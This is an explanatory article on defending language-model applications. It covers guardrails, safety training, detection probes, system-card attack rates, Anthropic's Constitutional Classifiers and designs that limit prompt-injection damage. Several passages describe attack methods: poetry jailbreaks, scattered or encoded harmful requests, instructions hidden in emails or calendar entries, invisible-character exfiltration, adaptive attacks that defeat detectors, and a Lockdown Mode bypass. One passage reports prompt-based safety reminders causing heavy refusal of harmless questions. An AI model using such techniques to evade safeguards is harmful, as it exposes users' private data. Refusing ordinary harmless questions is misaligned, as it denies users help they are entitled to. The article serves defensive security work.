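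According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that testers keep looking for new hostile prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. These recommendations do not depend on his theorem, and they aim to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average and spends *c*/*p*. For example, at 10 cents a try and one success in 1,000, the attacker spends $100 on average. An attacker who expects to gain $50 from a single victim would lose money. But if the same prompt works on 100 victims, the gain is $5,000, and the attack becomes unprofitable only if the success rate falls below one in 50,000.

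Fast updates, like those Sangfor makes to its guard model, therefore matter as much as a low attack success rate, because they reduce the number of victims an attacker can reuse a prompt on. Vassilev notes that when a weakness is found in one company's system, attackers soon try it on others.

Vassilev gives no figures for what either side would have to spend. He says that finding unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state, and that ordinary language gives attackers many more options against AI systems. The one player who beat Pangea's final room needed two days, and many attackers could put in that much time. Some attackers also don't need to make a profit. A government that wants one official's email may be willing to spend far more than the email would sell for on a criminal market.

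## Safety trained into the model compared with added guardrails

A model's maker can train it to refuse harmful requests. Because the model uses the same text and abilities to refuse as it does to answer, an attacker can't exploit requests that the model can interpret but a weaker filter can't. Nearly every model on the market has some safety training, so a developer who adds guardrails is usually adding a second defence, and many of the refusals that people credit to the guardrails may come from the model.

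### How makers train a model to refuse

Before safety training, people can coax a model into explaining how to buy illegal firearms. According to The Indian Express, developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and not others. They show the model thousands of requests it should refuse, and it learns to recognise similar requests it wasn't shown, but not all of them. Researchers in Italy got past the trained refusals of 31 AI systems by rewriting requests as poetry, which suggests that the systems relied partly on style to recognise harmful requests.

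Safety training has a measurable effect before the model starts its answer. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tried to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using only the probabilities a model gives to each possible first token of its answer. The method recognised none of the 520 harmful requests in one test set when used with Google's Gemma-7B before safety training, but 91 per cent when used with the safety-trained version. Its accuracy fell when it used the second or third token instead, which fits earlier research showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has begun a harmful answer may therefore be less likely to stop.

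Developers also collect attacks, including some that worked on earlier versions of the model, and train the model by rewarding it for handling them properly. An automated attacker can produce these examples much faster than people can. OpenAI trained one, called GPT-Red, through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

Defending against prompt injection requires a different kind of training, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source. The developer's system prompt outranks the user's messages, and both outrank text that the application retrieves or a tool returns. Training gives the model examples in which two sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. If an email in Daniel Ortiz's mailbox contains an instruction to forward his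 messages, the assistant should treat that instruction as part of the email's text and continue with Ortiz's request.

The hierarchy is a learned tendency, so low-ranking text can still influence the answer. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models to put the system prompt first, yet users' messages often made them break the system prompt's rule. The application also has to label each source correctly. Copilot's search page failed to do this in SearchLeak, so even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have given the attacker's text the same rank as the user's.

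### Which employee may see which record

Suppose a payroll officer and a curious colleague both ask the personnel chatbot for Ortiz's salary, in the same words. If the model receives the same text *x* both times, the probability of each possible answer is also the same:

*P*(answer | *x*, payroll officer) = *P*(answer | *x*, colleague).

Training can change how likely a model is to reveal private data, but if the text the model receives is the same for two people, it will be equally likely to reveal the data to either of them.

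The developer can add the user's identity and the company's access rules to the system prompt, which gives the model the information it needs to decide whether to disclose a record. But the model may apply the rules wrongly, or an attacker's prompt may make it ignore them, and by then private data such as a salary may already be in the model's input. Code that checks permissions before the look-up avoids these problems by retrieving only the records the user is allowed to see.

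The maker could not train the rule into the model either. It doesn't have the company's staff list, which changes whenever somebody switches departments, and stating a salary isn't generally harmful. Lee and colleagues note that safety training mainly targets explicit kinds of harm, and their method missed requests whose harm was indirect or depended on context. None of their examples involved staff records, so their findings support this point only indirectly.

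A model is no better than an added guardrail at checking a user's claim of authority. The Indian Express reports that the security firm LayerX found Claude would help attack a computer network if the user claimed a legitimate purpose. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX told Anthropic about it. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences, because a legitimate tester and an attacker can make the same request.

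### Costs, false refusals and a change of model

A separate guard model adds to the time and memory needed to answer each message, while trained refusals add almost nothing because they need no second model. Lee and colleagues timed three guard models on a single graphics processor that also held Llama 3 8B. Prompt Guard 2 took 15 milliseconds per message, Llama Guard 4 took 86 and WildGuard took 553. With Llama Guard 4 loaded, the system needed 37 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 15 gigabytes for a method that used no extra model.

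If a guardrail blocks too many harmless messages, a company can loosen it by changing its threshold. The company has much less control over a model's trained caution, and trying to adjust that caution through the system prompt can make the model refuse many harmless questions. Lee and colleagues tested Self-Reminder, a published method that adds a safety reminder to the prompt. On 500 harmless general-knowledge questions, it raised refusals from 1 to 372 for Llama 2 7B and from 6 to 7 for Qwen3 8B.

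Model developers say they are reducing false refusals. OpenAI, for example, claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Customers can benefit from these changes without doing anything, but an update can also change refusals they depended on.

Changing an application's model also changes its safety training. In Lee and colleagues' tests without any added defence, Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 438 of 520 harmful requests, and Qwen3 8B gave one. Both are small open models, so these results don't show how much today's leading products differ. An open model may also have lost its safety training, since free tools such as Heretic can remove it with little effort. A separate guard classifies a message the same way whichever model comes after it, though a new model may understand disguised text that the old one couldn't.

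### Prompt injection in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models, a document describing their tests and risks, gives separate results for direct and indirect prompt injection. In the version updated on 3 August, direct attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built, succeeded against the Sol model about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. TechRepublic points out that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that a real product will leak. The figure for direct attacks also comes from GPT-Red alone.

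According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. Attackers sometimes succeeded against the same model on Gray Swan's separate benchmark.

A zero attack success rate in one setting may not predict the rate in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards, but attacks often succeeded when the same model operated a graphical interface. Some attacks succeeded when the later Opus 4.8 worked on code, so the coding test had probably become harder. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers adaptive attackers in several such settings and includes a live bug bounty, which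 pays outsiders for attacks that work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in a note on the alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark from October, shows how misleading a test with fixed attacks can be. It tested agents built on seven models on 1,024 browser tasks. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at first, because the original attacks succeeded on 0.49 per cent of its tasks and 2.05 per cent of Sonnet 5's. When the attacker could revise each attack, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 65.23 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 30.66 per cent for Sonnet 5. Against the other five models, attacks succeeded on 79 to 95 per cent of tasks. Attacks that tried to change something in an application succeeded much less often than those that only tried to corrupt the answer.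 For Sonnet 5, the rates were 7.90 and 40.57 per cent respectively.

The attacker's successes also overlapped heavily. It beat Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, and on 284 of those it also beat all six other models. This suggests that a company gains little by having a second general-purpose model check the first on such tasks. It doesn't show that one prompt works on every model, because the attacker optimised against each model separately.

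### Cisco's tests over several turns

A model trained to refuse a request may do so when it arrives in a single message but comply during a longer conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a role or escalate gradually. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against some of the models.

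| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

The Grok result matters most to developers because turning on reasoning halved the attack success rate in conversations. A developer who turned it off to save time could lose much of the protection while still using the same model.

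The results for Amazon's models show a problem with the comparison. Having more turns can't in itself make an attacker weaker, because the attacker could still open with the single prompt that worked. The fall from 63.61 to 28.87 per cent must come largely from differences between the attacks in the two tests. Those differences may also account for part of the rise for other models.

The conversation figures are also less precise than one would expect from the number of attacks. Each model had only about 97 conversations, with about five attacks in each. Attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, but Cisco calculated its margins of error as if they were separate trials. Because the rates are calculated per attack, the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded could be considerably higher.

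Cisco has an interest in showing that models need more protection. Conley and Chang openly say that they chose many prompts because these were likely to succeed, and that they tested the models without a developer's system prompt or filters. The study therefore can't show how much a guardrail, Cisco's or anyone else's, would have helped.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Some developers add their own detectors around a model they have already trained. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow. The rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not private data. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. It increased computation by 23 per cent and refused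 0.38 per cent of real traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their further testing of the first design had exposed a gap between its two classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in terms that made sense only to somebody who had read the request. These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32.3 per cent.

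Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. It was more robust than the old pair but cost 50 per cent more to run. To save money, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic first and passed about 10 per cent of it to the larger one. A false alarm at this stage only uses extra computing time, so the small classifier can be set to flag exchanges on weak evidence.

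The small classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but it ran on all the traffic, while the large one ran on a tenth of it. The small classifier therefore accounted for (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10), or about 77 per cent, of their combined compute. In the final version, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the main model's internal signals.

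These signals, called activations, are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate guard model would need 8 billion. They average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger guard model, and the final score combines both:

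final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
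|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard model | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing. If the first design still added 23 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, the final design would add less than 1 per cent.

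The evidence on refusals is weaker. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent, but its rebuilt version of the first design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness comes from very few successful attacks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Nobody had found one against the system with two classifiers either, until experts outside the bounty programme did so using automated tools and a lot of effort.

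### Detectors that use the main model's signals

Other researchers have built internal detectors for models that anyone can download. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small network on the 4,096 activations in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The network has 12.6 million parameters, compared with WildGuard's 7 billion, and runs in less than a millisecond. It scored higher than WildGuard on one dataset (an F1 of 83.5 against 81.9) and lower on another (82.7 against 84.4). Khatri and colleagues, one of whom works for the AI company Wrynx, argue that outsiders can't easily counter a signal they can't observe, but they did not test this with attacks designed to evade the detector.

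Detectors that read a model's activations, called probes, can still learn the wrong signals. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) traces part of their apparent success to the position, length and formatting of the injected text, much as ordinary detectors rely on trigger words. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes whether the text contains an injection from whether the model obeyed it, since a single score can blur the two. A developer quarantining hostile email needs to know whether an injection is present, but investigating a leak requires knowing whether the model obeyed it.

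A probe also depends on its model. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on Llama caught 65 per cent of attacks that searched for inputs it would miss, while the corresponding probe on Mistral caught none. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to build and test a new probe, or ask the new model's maker for one.

Lee and colleagues' method, LADE, tries to avoid this by using the probabilities of the first token instead of activations. It selects the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests, then blocks any new request whose pattern is close enough to those of known harmful ones. The list of tokens carries over from one model to another, but the error rate may not. LADE blocked 82 of 500 harmless requests on Mistral 7B, but only one of those 82 on Llama 3 8B.

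In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a test of LADE and four guard models against an attacker with complete knowledge of each. An automated search looked for text that would make Llama 3 8B begin a harmful answer and get past the detector. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each detector caught, first when the search was not set up to evade the detector and then when it was.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
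|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Every detector became much weaker, but LADE still caught 24 of 50 prompts and WildGuard caught 11. Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's advantage to its use of the main model's own first-token probabilities. An attacker can fool a separate guard by adding text that doesn't affect the main model, but to fool LADE he has to change those probabilities while still getting a harmful answer from the same model. The explanation is plausible, but the test used one kind of attack, and the researchers had designed both that attack and LADE.

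Users can add examples of attacks LADE missed without retraining anything. This raised detection of one family of attacks from 42 to 93.5 per cent, but increased false alarms from 2.22 to 5.42 per cent. When the attacker adapted again, detection fell to 48 per cent.

### What another layer adds

Anthropic's spokesperson told The Indian Express that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others", referring to the company's layers of protection. Some evidence supports this for layers that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a guard model ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two guard models did, and stopped more attacks when combined than the two guard models did. They chose the best weights for combining the models on the same data they used for the comparison, which may slightly overstate the benefit, although equal weights did almost as well.

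*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which an attack designed against a probe cut the share of injections the probe caught from 100 to 47.5 per cent. The same attack barely affected a separate text classifier, whose catch rate fell from 62.5 to 60 per cent. If the two detectors' misses were independent, only 21 per cent of the attacks would get past both. But this attack targeted only the probe. When Nasr and colleagues aimed adaptive attacks at several detectors together, combining the detectors did not stop the attacks.

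The argument that layers of protection create false confidence starts from this difference. A company may multiply miss rates that its supplier measured separately, or assume that the model will refuse whatever the guardrail lets through. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt can work on the layers one at a time, as the researchers behind EchoLeak did. Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who also runs Gray Swan, told The Indian Express that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

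Confidence in a working safeguard can also cancel its benefit if it leads a company to expose more data. In the tests that allowed 200 tries against Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards made the attacker about 27 per cent less likely to succeed. The expected loss is the chance of success multiplied by the value of what the attacker can reach. If a company responded to this result by connecting the assistant to more of its files, and that value rose by 40 per cent, its expected loss would be slightly higher than it had been without the safeguards.

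## Designing applications so that a failed guardrail exposes little

Guardrails lower an attacker's chance of success. Developers can also lower the value of the data an attacker can reach, because a model can disclose only what it learned in training, what the application gives it to read and what its tools return. If a record is kept out of all three, the application doesn't need a guardrail to detect it in an answer.

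Information a model learns in training is the hardest to control afterwards, because the model answers every user from the same parameters. Text and tool results reach the model through ordinary code, which can check who is asking. That code can serve as a trust boundary, a point beyond which a system must not trust data or instructions without enforcement. Robust Intelligence in effect recommended this after its 2023 tests.

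### Removing data and checking permissions

The simplest measure is to leave out data that the application never needs. A chatbot that answers questions about leave has no use for Social Security numbers, so the developer can drop that column when copying the personnel table for the chatbot. No prompt can then retrieve the numbers from the chatbot's copy, but the developer still has to look for other copies in notes, attachments and logs.

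One user may need data that another isn't allowed to see, so the application has to apply each user's permissions before it retrieves anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to give an agent no more access than its user has, and less where they can. The application has to take the user's identity from the login, since anyone can type "I work in payroll" into a chat.

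The database needs that identity too. If the chatbot connects through a single account that can read everything, the database can't distinguish Daniel Ortiz from a payroll officer and will run whatever query the model writes. Many databases can instead filter rows by user, so a query for all salaries returns only those the user may see.

It is safer for an application to search only the documents the user may read than to search every document and discard the forbidden ones afterwards, because the discarding step can fail. The search index often holds its own copy of the permissions, and if that copy isn't updated when an employee moves from payroll to sales, searches would still return payroll files. Saved answers can also expose private data if the application reuses one employee's answer for another who may not read the same documents.

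A valid credential lets an agent into a system, but it doesn't authorise every action the agent could take there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes this distinction, and developers can enforce it with narrow tools. A tool that runs any database query lets the model read or change everything the account can, while a tool that returns a leave balance gives it only that balance.

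### Three designs for one staff table

Suppose the company has 500 employees and keeps 12 fields on each, including salary, bank account, Social Security number and leave balance, for a total of 6,000 values. 450 employees may see only their own record, 45 managers may also see the records of ten staff each, and five payroll officers may see every record.

If every rail fails and the model does whatever an attacker tells it to, the permission checks still work, because the database enforces them outside the guardrail framework. If the developer had built them as execution rails, they would have failed too.

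If the model reads the whole table, any user can get all 6,000 values, including every colleague's salary and bank account. If the application gives the model only the records the user may see, Ortiz can get only the 12 fields of his own record. The narrowest design gives the model no records, only a tool that returns one employee's leave balance if the user may see that employee's record. Ortiz can then get only one number, his own leave balance.

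The table shows how many values a user, or an attacker who controls that user's session, could collect with unlimited questions.

| User | Model reads whole table | Model reads permitted records | Tool returns one permitted field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | 6,000 | 12 | 1 |
| Manager | 6,000 | 132 | 11 |
| Payroll officer | 6,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Average over all 500 users | 6,000 | 83 | 7 |

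The five payroll officers are 1 per cent of the users but account for about 73 per cent of the average in both restricted designs. Permissions do little to limit the damage when an attacker takes over a payroll officer's session, because the officer is allowed to see the whole table. Limiting how many records the chatbot can fetch in an hour would help more, and it would rarely hinder an officer who handles one employee's query at a time.

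The values also differ in sensitivity. With the one-field tool, an attacker in a payroll officer's session could learn everyone's remaining leave, which is a much smaller loss than 500 bank accounts. The Social Security numbers never reach the model, so non-interference holds for them, and thirty yes-or-no questions would reveal nothing about them.

This protection works only if the tool checks the employee number against the identity from the login, because the model supplies that number. Without this check, Ortiz could get all 500 leave balances, though still no salaries.

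The narrow design also answers far fewer questions. A chatbot with the whole table could say which department has the most unused leave, but one with a single tool couldn't. The developer has to write another tool for each new kind of question, and some of those tools will reveal more than they seem to. Suppose one returns the average salary in a department, and Ortiz works in a department of two. If he earns 40,000 and the average is 45,000, he can work out that his colleague earns 50,000. The tool could refuse to report on small groups, but even in a large one, the change in the average when somebody joins can reveal the newcomer's salary.

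### Approving actions and choosing destinations

Permissions that limit what an assistant can look up don't control what it does with the data afterwards. If it can send email or change records, the developer may require a person to approve each action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that checking a draft is much harder through a voice interface than on a screen. Even a careful reader can miss data if an attacker has made the model encode it in invisible characters.

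The person approving an email needs to see the exact recipient and text that the tool will send, rather than a summary written by the model, because an attacker may control the model. The approval also has to come from someone whose interests are at stake. If a curious colleague is trying to get Ortiz's salary, asking that colleague to confirm the request does not protect Ortiz.

The developer can also restrict where output goes. A fixed list of recipients is easy to enforce, but it doesn't protect data if an approved service passes it on, as happened in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. A trusted application can also leak data if the assistant writes a private detail into a document that outsiders can read. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's advice that such actions are risky when administrators can't verify who will see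 the result.

For web browsing, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting an agent open only addresses returned by a trusted source, so that it can't put private text into an address it builds itself. The agent's choice of page can still reveal information. If an attacker can see which of 1,024 pages the agent opens, each visit can reveal up to 10 bits, and three visits are enough to reveal a nine-digit number. The trusted sites therefore need to be ones whose visitor records the attacker can't read.

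### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Even with permissions and approved destinations in place, the model still chooses which tool to call and what to put in the call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict this choice. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. An ordinary agent reads the calendar and then decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in a calendar entry could make it search the mailbox and write to a stranger. In the plan-then-execute design, the model plans both actions, fetching today's entries and emailing them to John Doe, before it reads the calendar. The hidden instruction can't add a search or change the address, but it can still change the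 body of the email, because the calendar entries go into it.

In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. If the task is to find an address on a web page and email it, the quarantined model finds the address and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model calls the email tool with that label, and the software fills in the address only when it runs the call. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but can't give the privileged model new instructions.

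CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class it as code-then-execute. The model turns the user's request into a short computer program, which then runs on the untrusted data. For the schedule, the program would have three lines, which read the calendar, have a model without tools format the entries, and send the result to John Doe. The program shows which steps will run and where each piece of data goes, so software can check both, and a person asked to approve the task can review them.

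The table compares all six designs.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the application loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Anything the developer didn't put on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action | Plans that depend on earlier results |
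| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide up by document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads without tools | Change the text or value returned | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the data arrives | Change the values that the program handles | Tasks whose steps nobody can write in advance |
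| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Distort the query made from that message | Replies that reflect the user's wording |

Context minimisation guards against hostile users, while most of the other designs guard against hostile documents. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount, the model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The application then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply using only the offers.

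The losses in the last column can be serious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers business questions from a database. Normally the agent reads the results of a query and tries another if they don't answer the question. If the model can't read the results, it can't correct the query, and the user gets whatever the first one returned. Other tasks require following instructions in untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever their landlord's latest email requests, a plan written before the assistant reads the email can't be complete.

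They expect the designs to limit email and calendar work less, because the choice of steps seldom depends on what a message says. They argue for such judgements in ten case studies but don't measure how many tasks an agent completes under each design. They consider it out of reach to make general-purpose agents safe with current models, so their designs protect an agent by limiting it to one application.

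### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule is simpler to apply than any of the six designs. An agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the last property, so it also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

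Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or restrict its sending to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has checked. Limiting the senders is probably the weakest option, because an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account.

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening the company's files. An injected instruction from the web could still distort the agent's answer, but the agent could not send the files out.

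The rule is a poor guide for the staff chatbot. A chatbot that reads the whole personnel table and only displays answers has untrusted users and private data, but arguably no external communication. It would satisfy the rule even though any employee could read everyone's salary. A developer could avoid this by counting the chatbot's answers as external communication. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Least privilege would rule out giving the chatbot access to the whole table.

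Human approval is the other weakness. Meta lets an agent keep all three properties if a person confirms its actions, but acknowledges that the person may confirm without reading. It also expects the rule to suit some valuable uses poorly, such as background processes, because nobody is available to approve the actions.

### Official advice on the remaining risk

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to expect some prompt injection to succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, its technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers solved that problem by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, and David C thinks prompt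 injection may never have a complete solution.

He describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker without those privileges tricks into misusing them. Developers can normally repair such a program, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He advises imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. If the organisation couldn't tolerate the result, the application may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

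David C mentions a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would lose access to Ortiz's files until it finished with the email. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

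In May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC advised against ever giving an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data and said an agent isn't ready for deployment if its operators can't contain it. In its latest advice, interim guidance dated 20 August, the NCSC recommends isolating agents from other systems, tightly controlling their access and keeping people involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT quotes the NCSC's warning against relying on prompts alone.

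The software-security foundation OWASP takes a similar view. The leaders of its project on language-model risks, Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to strengthen the system around it so that a compromised model does limited damage, the Japanese site TechFeed reports. The project published its latest list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026, with prompt injection again first. Disclosure of sensitive information is second and excessive agency, meaning more power to act than a task requires, is third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

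The ranking is weaker evidence than the advice. OWASP collected 7,714 public incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, but TechFeed says these incidents count for only about a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' votes make up the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that prompt injection ranks first despite few recorded cases. Practitioners may be overestimating the danger, or public records may miss most attacks.

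### Data that the user is allowed to send

Correct permissions don't prevent an assistant from sending its user's data to somebody else. In a demonstration by the security company Check Point, ChatGPT fetched information from a victim's Gmail account and passed it to an attacker, using access the victim had already granted, according to InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT που επέτρεπε πρόσβαση* (2026).

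Separating text from decisions may not prevent a leak either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, the planned steps and the address are still correct, but the email can carry a hidden instruction that makes the assistant look up extra information and include it in the reply. Checks on the steps and destination would pass, so only a check on the content could catch the leak.

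### A bug in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A service can block most of these routes by cutting all outside connections. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. Fixed code enforces the restriction, so it doesn't depend on a detector to flag suspicious requests.

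Help Net Security reports that, in exchange for this protection, users lose Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, and Agent Mode, which acts on websites. Search results may also be out of date. On personal accounts, ChatGPT can't connect live to other applications or change anything in them. The mode doesn't block hostile instructions, so one in a stored page or an uploaded file could still distort an answer. OpenAI recommends it only for people who handle sensitive data. Willison (2026) welcomed the mode but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined data thief.

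Check Point then found a gap in the restrictions. ChatGPT can preview a web page it has written, and the preview could open a window that Lockdown Mode didn't control. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains that a hostile custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share) could use this to send a user's messages to an attacker. In the older desktop application, this worked without a click. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers to the user's "entire chat history", but Clubic describes only the theft of messages from a chat with the hostile GPT.

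On 18 September, OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible, and Check Point confirmed in a second test that its method no longer worked. An advantage of fixed rules in code over a detector is that the developer can correct a known mistake exactly and check the correction. Until the mistake is corrected, though, the same method can work every time, whereas a detector may stop some attempts. Check Point's second test covered only the route it had found. Lockdown Mode leaves ChatGPT's memory and file uploads unchanged, so the damage from another such bug would depend on how much private material the user had given ChatGPT.
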